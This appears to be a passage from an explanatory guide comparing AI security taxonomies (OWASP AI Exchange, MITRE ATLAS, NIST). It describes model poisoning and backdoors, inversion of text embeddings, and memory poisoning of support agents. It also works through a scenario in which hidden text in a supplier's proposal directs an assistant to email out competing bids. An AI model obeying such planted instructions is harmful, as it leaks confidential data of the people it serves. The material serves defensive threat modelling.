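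Engineers can record a checksum of the approved parameters and check it again before deployment. They can also sign the model cryptographically. For a language model, the signature has to cover the configuration files, the code and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as well as the parameters, because a change to any of them may alter the model's behaviour.

In supply-chain model poisoning, the model has already been manipulated when the organisation obtains it. The organisation can choose suppliers carefully, verify where a model came from and run it in isolation first, but it cannot protect the supplier's database. If it has the model's parameters, it can also try to remove a backdoor by pruning, which deletes parts of the network that the task does not need, or by training the model further on clean data.

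One method, selective amnesia, makes a model forget both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, this takes clean data equal to about 0.1 per cent of the original training set, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than retraining. Success on this dataset is weak evidence that the method would work on a large language model.

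### Who is responsible for which threat

The threats that an organisation has to handle itself depend on who trains the model and who runs it, two of the questions in the threat-modelling procedure. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the organisation protects itself | What it needs assurance about |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier trains and hosts the model | Its application, prompts, retrieved documents, tool permissions and handling of output | Poisoning before deployment, tampering with the live model, storage of prompts |
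| A supplier trains the model and the organisation runs it | All of the above, plus the stored model and the servers | Poisoning before delivery |
| The organisation trains or adapts the model | All of the above, plus the training data, the training process and the decision to release | Any data or base model from outside |

Many products combine these arrangements, for example by using a hosted language model with a classifier that the organisation trained. The guide therefore advises recording responsibilities for each component.

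The OWASP AI Exchange also mentions the same attack under two headings. If someone corrupts a supplier's training data, the supplier faces data poisoning and its customer faces supply-chain model poisoning. This distinction makes sense for choosing controls, since the supplier can check the data and the customer usually cannot. But the customer depends on the supplier for information, and the Exchange notes that suppliers are typically not very open about their security measures.

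### Leaks from the development environment

An intruder or a careless employee can leak training and test data from the development environment. Data can also leak from systems outside that environment, such as a supplier's cloud to which an organisation has sent its documents to fine-tune a model.

A thief can use stolen model parameters for the same purposes as a copy made by exfiltration. This threat does not apply if the developer has published the model. Leaked source code and configuration reveal how the engineers prepared the data and trained the model. The OWASP AI Exchange has a separate entry for this leak, but the AI Security Matrix has no row for it.

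In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. A single break-in then cannot expose all the data, but some of it can leak from more places, and any participant may try to poison the model. A dishonest operator of the central server may also be able to reconstruct participants' data from the changes they send.

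### Break-ins to the running system

The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers ordinary attacks on a live system that have consequences specific to AI. It leaves the question of how attackers break in to other guides. The chapter now also lists agents that act outside their permitted scope, and it includes agent isolation among the threats, although isolation is a control.

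An intruder who can change files on the server can alter the deployed model's parameters, which has much the same effect as poisoning the model during development. The intruder can also manipulate the model's input or output. If someone intercepts a fraud detector's answers and replaces "fraud" with "legitimate", the checksum of the parameters still matches. Operators therefore need to protect the connections to the model as well as the stored file.

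The OWASP AI Exchange puts side-channel attacks in the same class as intrusions that copy a model's parameters from the server. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns about a model from its response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Operators can defend against these attacks by adding random delays, shielding the hardware or running the model in a trusted execution environment. Timing attacks fit this class awkwardly, since anyone who can query a model can measure its response times without breaking in.

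### Malicious output and leaked prompts

If a website inserts a model's answer into a page unchanged, a malicious script in the answer can send a visitor's data to an attacker. Web developers prevent this the same way they do for other untrusted text, by encoding the output so the browser displays the script as text.

A manipulated model can also put sensitive data into the web address of an image. When the browser loads the image, it sends the address, including the data, to the attacker's server without the user having to click anything. The OWASP AI Exchange says this is not injection by the classic definition, but includes it because the mechanism is similar.

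Input leaks are a particular concern when prompts go to a hosted model, because the supplier has to process the prompts unencrypted. The supplier may also keep logs, and a court may order it to hand them over. When the system adds retrieved documents to a prompt, the supplier can receive pages of company records along with an employee's short question.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Systems that retrieve documents usually keep copies outside the archive that protects the originals. They also store an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the system can find relevant passages by comparing a question's embedding with the stored ones.

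An embedding looks meaningless to a person, but an attacker may be able to reconstruct the text from it. Let E be the encoder, the model that turns text into embeddings, and let e be a stolen embedding. The attacker looks for the text x whose embedding is most similar to e:

x* = argmaxₓ S(E(x), e), where S(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

S is the cosine similarity, which reaches its maximum of 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Trying every possible text would take far too long, so the attacker starts with a guess, compares its embedding with e and improves the guess step by step.

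In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. Their method, Vec2Text, needs a separate reconstruction model for each encoder. They trained one on 5 million pairs of texts and embeddings, which took two days on four graphics processors.

The 92 per cent figure does not apply to embeddings in general. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports 94 per cent for a repeat of the same test, but 4.8 per cent for another test with texts of about the same length, compared with 60.9 per cent in the original study. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), which applies Vec2Text to commercial encoders, cautions against treating its results as a direct replication of the 92 per cent figure.

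*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed the need to train a separate inversion model for each encoder. A language model proposes next words, and a search keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen embedding. The search then looks for better paraphrases of the best result. A correction model, trained once and usable with any encoder, can bring the wording closer to the original.

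The reconstructions are less exact than Vec2Text's best. On web passages, they scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 for overlap with the original words. They can still contain the important facts. From the embedding of a passage about tree removal, the method recovered the tree's height (45 feet) and the price (about $450).

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on emails from the energy company Enron, taking about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor. They asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original, and it answered yes for 82 to 92 per cent of them, depending on the encoder. This is a lenient test, because revealing an email's subject would be enough to count as a leak, though a thief looking for confidential business information may not need more than that.

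Adding noise to the embeddings offered little protection. A small amount hardly affected the reconstructions, and enough to reduce the overlap scores to 30–38 made the embeddings useless for retrieval.

Both methods require the attacker to query the encoder, which is often possible because many systems use public encoders. The OWASP AI Exchange describes the attack as needing no model queries, which is true of the chatbot's language model but not of the encoder in these experiments.

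The guide says that if someone can turn leaked embeddings back into text, a company should treat the documents as exposed, even if it would otherwise classify the leak as minor because "only the embeddings leaked". That may change its assessment of whether EU data protection law requires it to report the breach. Because the text may be recoverable, backups of embeddings need as much protection as the documents, and sending text to an outside embedding service counts as sharing the text.

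### False entries in an agent's memory

An attacker who can change augmentation data can change a model's behaviour without modifying its parameters. Forging a document's date or source, even with its text unchanged, may be enough to make the system retrieve it or the model treat it as reliable.

Agents complicate the classification because they write to their own memory. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a customer support system whose agents share a store of product knowledge. An attacker sends a support request containing an invented return policy. One agent saves a summary, and other agents repeat the policy to customers until somebody finds and removes the entry.

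More than one name fits this case, as with a document planted in a retrieval system. The attacker plants text for a model to read later, as in indirect prompt injection, but the text is a false claim, as in data poisoning. The guide uses this case as its example of augmentation data manipulation.

To separate such cases, the OWASP AI Exchange looks at where the hostile content is and how long it lasts:

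- In-context manipulation affects the material that an agent is using in the current session. The guide generally treats it as prompt injection.
- Persistent memory poisoning corrupts long-term memory or a knowledge base from which agents retrieve information later. It works much like data poisoning, but at runtime.
- Cross-session state persistence means that hostile content survives from one session into the next, even if it first arrived in an ordinary prompt.

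The invented return policy passes through all of these categories, from the first agent's context to the shared store and then to other customers' sessions. The categories are therefore more like stages of an attack than separate attacks, but they help a defender choose controls. Operators can clear an agent's context between tasks, restrict which agents may write to shared memory, and check an entry before another agent reads it. Recording who wrote each entry and when makes false entries easier to trace.

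The example's placement among the runtime conventional threats is harder to justify. The guide describes augmentation data manipulation as the result of a conventional attack on stored or transmitted data, but this attacker submits a request like any other customer, without breaking into anything. The rule that sorts threats by attack surface makes this an input threat.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that operators treat shared memory as untrusted input and filter it like a user's message. It acknowledges that malicious entries are still hard to distinguish from legitimate ones at scale, and relies on restricted write access to limit the damage when detection fails.

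## How the taxonomy compares with MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

The invented return policy is hard to place because the AI Exchange sorts threats by where and when the attacker acts. MITRE ATLAS instead follows the steps of an attack. The taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks first by the type of AI, then by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

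### ATLAS and the steps of an attack

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Each column of the ATLAS matrix covers one tactic, which is an aim an attacker has during an attack, such as getting into a system, running commands there or taking data out. The column lists the techniques that serve that aim.

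In MITRE ATLAS, a technique can appear under several tactics. For example, an attacker may evade a model to get into a system, to stay hidden once inside, or to do the final damage. The Exchange's matrix lists evasion in one place, whatever the attacker does next.

Most of the tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains the two that are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers the attacker's level of access, from querying a public service to holding the parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or building a backdoor. The Exchange covers both subjects within its entries on particular threats. For example, it divides evasion by the attacker's knowledge of the model.

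The May 2026 release of ATLAS had 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 including sub-techniques. In August, EC-Council, a certification body for security professionals, also counted 57 case studies and 35 countermeasures. The catalogue is growing quickly. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. MITRE has since switched to monthly releases and added many entries on AI agents, so a count is of little use without a version number.

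ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. The AI Security Matrix has no such grades, though they would help its readers, because the guide recommends considering past incidents and attempts when estimating how likely an attack is.

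### NIST and the attacker's goals

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) presents NIST's taxonomy and a glossary, intended to give future standards and guides a common language. The taxonomy treats predictive AI, such as a fraud detector, separately from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It also distinguishes attacks on training from attacks on a deployed model.

CyberDefenders' *Adversarial AI and Machine Learning* summarises the four goals NIST assigns to attackers. An attacker may want to make the model useless (availability breakdown), make it produce wrong output (integrity violation), or extract data or the model itself (privacy compromise). For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, meaning getting a model to produce harmful content it was meant to refuse.

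The attacker's capabilities include control over the training data or the model, and the ability to send queries. For generative AI, they also include "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read. The attacker's knowledge ranges from complete access to the model's parameters to none. For example, a fraudster who disguises a payment by trial and error is attacking the integrity of a deployed predictive model, using query access and no inside knowledge. The Exchange would call this zero-knowledge evasion.

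Three of NIST's goals roughly match the Exchange's "disclose", "deceive" and "disrupt", but NIST's misuse goal has no separate counterpart in the Exchange. The Exchange treats a jailbreak as direct prompt injection that harms the integrity of the model's behaviour, so the attacker's goal would be "deceive". But no one is deceived when someone persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a poison.

In practice, the taxonomies differ in who decides how much the harm matters. The OWASP AI Exchange leaves this to the organisation that deploys the model. It suggests considering whether it is a problem if a user who wants to be offended gets an offensive answer, or if a user obtains a recipe that other AI systems would also provide. This is a reasonable way for a company to set priorities, but it may give too little weight to people outside the company whom the answer could harm. A separate misuse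 goal makes that harm harder to overlook.

### Matching the entries

The Exchange uses OpenCRE to link its entries to other documents. OpenCRE, which van der Veer helped to found, is a catalogue of common security requirements, each with links to the relevant passages in different standards. With a shared catalogue, ten standards need only ten sets of links instead of 45 pairwise comparisons.

A link shows that two entries are related, not that they have the same scope. OWASP links direct prompt injection to ATLAS's "LLM Prompt Injection", which also includes the indirect form. It links evasion to "Evade ML Model", a technique that ATLAS now calls "Evade AI Model". The other matches in this table follow from the definitions in the three taxonomies:

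| Attack | AI Exchange | MITRE ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evasion, an input threat | Evade AI Model | Evasion, under predictive AI |
| Poisoning | Separate entries for data, the development environment, suppliers and the running system | Poison Training Data; Manipulate AI Model | Poisoning, under predictive AI; supply-chain attacks, under generative AI |
| Membership inference | One entry together with model inversion | Infer Training Data Membership | Membership inference, a privacy attack |
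| Model extraction | Model exfiltration | Extract AI Model; Create Proxy AI Model | Model extraction, a privacy attack |
| Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, an input threat | Indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection | Indirect prompt injection, under generative AI |
| Misuse | No separate goal; jailbreaks count as direct prompt injection | LLM Jailbreak, but no separate tactic | Misuse, a separate goal |
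| Copying a parameter file after a break-in | Direct model leak, at runtime or during development | Ordinary exfiltration techniques | No separate attack class |
| Gathering information before an attack | No separate threat | Reconnaissance, a tactic | No separate attack class |

Poisoning shows why few of the matches are exact. The Exchange divides it by where the tampering happens, while NIST, for predictive AI, focuses more on the effect, such as whether the poison degrades the model generally or plants a backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor through several of the Exchange's routes and can also use each route to cause other effects in NIST's taxonomy.

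ATLAS lists model extraction in two places because an attacker may want the copied model itself or may use it for another attack. In the second case, the attacker uses the copied model to develop adversarial inputs, according to ATLAS data republished by MISP, an open platform for sharing threat information. The Exchange has one entry for both purposes because the defences against the copying are the same.

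### One attack classified three ways

Suppose a company's AI assistant reads incoming documents and can search confidential files and send email. A supplier submits a proposal with hidden text that tells the assistant to find the competing bids and email them to an outside address.

The Exchange classifies this as indirect prompt injection, an input threat, because the harmful text reaches the model as part of its input and nobody has broken into the company's servers. The loss of the bids is the impact of the manipulated behaviour. This classification leads to controls such as marking the proposal as untrusted, restricting the assistant's access to files, and asking a person to approve outgoing emails.

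ATLAS breaks the same attack into steps. The supplier writes the instructions (Resource Development) and gets them into the company (Initial Access). The assistant follows them (Execution), gathers the bids (Collection) and emails them out (Exfiltration). ATLAS has a specific technique for the last step, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". The sequence helps a team investigate the incident, because each step may leave traces in a different place, such as the document store, the assistant's log, the file server or the mail server.

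NIST's taxonomy would classify this as an attack on a deployed generative model, with privacy compromise as the supplier's goal and resource control as the capability. The supplier doesn't need to know the model's parameters. If the hidden text were instead an instruction to recommend the supplier's proposal, the goal would change to integrity violation. The Exchange would still classify the threat as indirect prompt injection, and in ATLAS only the later steps would change.

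### Which threats the decision tree removes

Organisations use the Exchange's decision tree, the threat-modelling procedure described earlier, to check first whether each attack is possible in their system, then whether the result would do enough harm to need treatment. According to the guide, organisations often have protections against threats that do not matter to them.

The company in the example uses a supplier's model without training it further, so it can drop the threats to its own training process. It still needs assurance that the supplier's model has not been poisoned. It can also drop evasion if it does not use the assistant for classification. It still has to address prompt injection, leaks of prompts, and malicious code in the output. It also needs to protect the confidential files, because the guide's questions about leaking training data also apply to retrieved data.

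The assistant's email function makes the prompt injection more serious. A data leak through a manipulated agent requires three conditions: the attacker can get text into the model's input, the agent can reach sensitive data, and the agent can send that data where the attacker will see it. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and refers readers to the software developer Simon Willison for details. If the company removes the email function and the assistant has no other way to send data out, the hidden text can no longer make it leak the bids. The OWASP AI Exchange then treats the threat as theoretical, if leakage was the company's only concern.

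Both conditions are easy to misjudge. Even without an email function, the assistant may be able to send data out through a web link or an image address in its answer. And a company worried only about leaks may overlook that the hidden text can bias the assistant's advice on which bid to accept. The result also holds only for the system as it was assessed. According to the guide, changing a tool, prompt or retrieval source can invalidate earlier evidence, so adding a calendar function that can invite outsiders would be a reason to go through the tree again.

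Assessors following the procedure consider motive as well as technical conditions. In the guide's example, a patient who sends in a photograph of a skin complaint usually has no reason to fool the diagnostic model, so evasion is uninteresting there. The guide also gives an exception, in which the patient might paint on a rash to claim compensation from a restaurant. The answers therefore depend heavily on which motives the assessor can imagine.

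ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy can describe these changes, but they are not risk assessments. A company could use the Exchange's tree to decide that a leak is possible, then use ATLAS to work out how the attack might proceed and where to look for it.

### One taxonomy for all AI

The OWASP AI Exchange says that, in terms of threats, generative AI is "not that different" from other AI, although some risks are higher, some are lower and a few are new. It also says that some groups of controls differ substantially, mainly those that involve data science, such as adding noise to training data.

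The matrix supports this view to some extent. Of its 18 rows, only the two on prompt injection concern generative models by definition. A fraud detector and a chatbot both have parameters that attackers can copy, training data they can poison, and computing resources they can exhaust. Even hand-written rules fit parts of the matrix, since attackers can look for loopholes in them or train a model to imitate their decisions. NIST's taxonomy covers machine learning, so it leaves out rule-based systems.

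But counting rows gives too little weight to prompt injection, which the guide calls the key threat in most agentic systems, especially in its indirect form. The decision tree also starts with whether the model is generative, so a company with a chatbot and a company with a fraud detector take different paths through the same taxonomy.

The Exchange also estimates that the risk of model inversion and membership inference is typically low to zero for generative AI. NIST describes these attacks mainly under predictive AI. Both documents would lead a reader to similar priorities for these attacks, although the Exchange presents a single list and NIST has separate parts for predictive and generative AI.

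NIST's split between predictive and generative AI is useful when attackers use different methods against each type. For example, an attacker can change a web page so that a chatbot reads new instructions, which has no close equivalent in an attack on a fraud detector. The split is less convenient for attacks that affect both types, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many attacks on predictive AI, including poisoning and model extraction, also apply to generative AI.

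A language model that filters spam is harder to place in NIST's taxonomy because it is a generative model doing a predictive task. Its owner needs to read about evasion in the part on predictive AI and about prompt injection in the part on generative AI. The Exchange handles this case more neatly, because the reader's answer about evasion depends on whether the system classifies things, not on the type of model. The Exchange's single taxonomy works well for threats to stored data and models, but for input threats it relies on questions that bring back much of NIST's distinction between predictive and generative AI.

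### What published comparisons examined

Several published comparisons include ATLAS or NIST, but most of them examine OWASP's top ten lists or other OWASP documents and leave out the Exchange:

| Comparison | What it examined | Did it include the Exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Ogbanufe and Agrawal | ATLAS case studies and the OWASP Top 10 | No |
| CoSAI | ATLAS, NIST risk frameworks and OWASP documents on generative AI | Not among the frameworks its summary names |
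| Packt | A book's own threat list, NIST's 2023 edition and the Exchange | Yes |

In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 and found substantial but uneven agreement. Some OWASP categories were underrepresented in ATLAS, and some vulnerabilities were specific to one type of input, such as images or text. The OWASP list also did not cover how attackers prepare.

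These results do not necessarily apply to the Exchange, which covers more than the Top 10. For example, it discusses instructions hidden in images and sound, and it has an entry on leaks of input data, which according to the Exchange are not covered by the 2026 Top 10 for language models. The finding about preparation seems to apply at least partly. The guide explains how attackers develop inputs on a substitute model, but its matrix has no entry for reconnaissance or for acquiring tools.

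*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, reviews how well existing frameworks help defenders protect AI-specific assets. Its summary mentions NIST's general risk management frameworks but not NIST's attack taxonomy, so the paper's conclusions are of little use for comparing that taxonomy with the Exchange's.

Packt's *AI threat taxonomy mapping*, from a book on attacks against AI, maps the book's list of threats to both the Exchange and NIST's taxonomy. It describes the mapping as relatively straightforward because the sources largely agree. Most of the book's entries had a direct match in NIST's. NIST offered more subcategories of attack, while the book included conventional security threats and divided supply-chain attacks more finely. The Exchange also differs from NIST in having a whole class for conventional threats. The mapping used NIST's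 2023 edition, so it cannot show how the current documents compare.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) discusses ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy as existing frameworks, then proposes its own taxonomy covering both security and safety. It ranges from harmful output to collusion between agents. This wider scope would include failures that involve no attacker, most of which the Exchange deliberately leaves out.

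### The 2026 mapping project

OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026), a snapshot of the guide from 21 April, lists a "harmonization" project to close gaps and map the guide to NIST, ATLAS and ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and IT. Van der Veer was one of the project's two leaders, and a major update was due before summer.

On the day of that snapshot, the Exchange and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, hosted a forum in Arlington, Virginia. According to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), the participants founded a group, MOSAIC, to coordinate AI security guidance. Van der Veer said its job was to connect existing frameworks rather than build another. The Exchange also introduced a beta version of a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE that links terms, controls and concepts across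 the participants' standards.

This gave the Exchange a working system of cross-references. The April snapshot said OpenCRE would link AI security controls "soon", and by August the guide's overview said OpenCRE linked both controls and threats. But the August version still listed the harmonization project among the work due before summer 2026, and did not say which gaps the project had found or closed.

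Of the three intended partners, NIST joined MOSAIC, but the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) does not list MITRE or ETSI among the charter members. The Exchange already had some links to ATLAS. The guide connects to ETSI's work indirectly, by mapping its controls to the 13 principles of a British government code of practice, which ETSI used as the basis for its own AI security requirements. That mapping helps an organisation compare countermeasures, but it does not show how the threats correspond.

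MOSAIC's *News & announcements* lists the group's next steps, which include mapping the participating initiatives and holding talks on agreeing definitions and building on OpenCRE. Shared definitions would help with cases such as model theft, where "extraction", "exfiltration" and "leak" can refer to the same attack or to different ones depending on the document.
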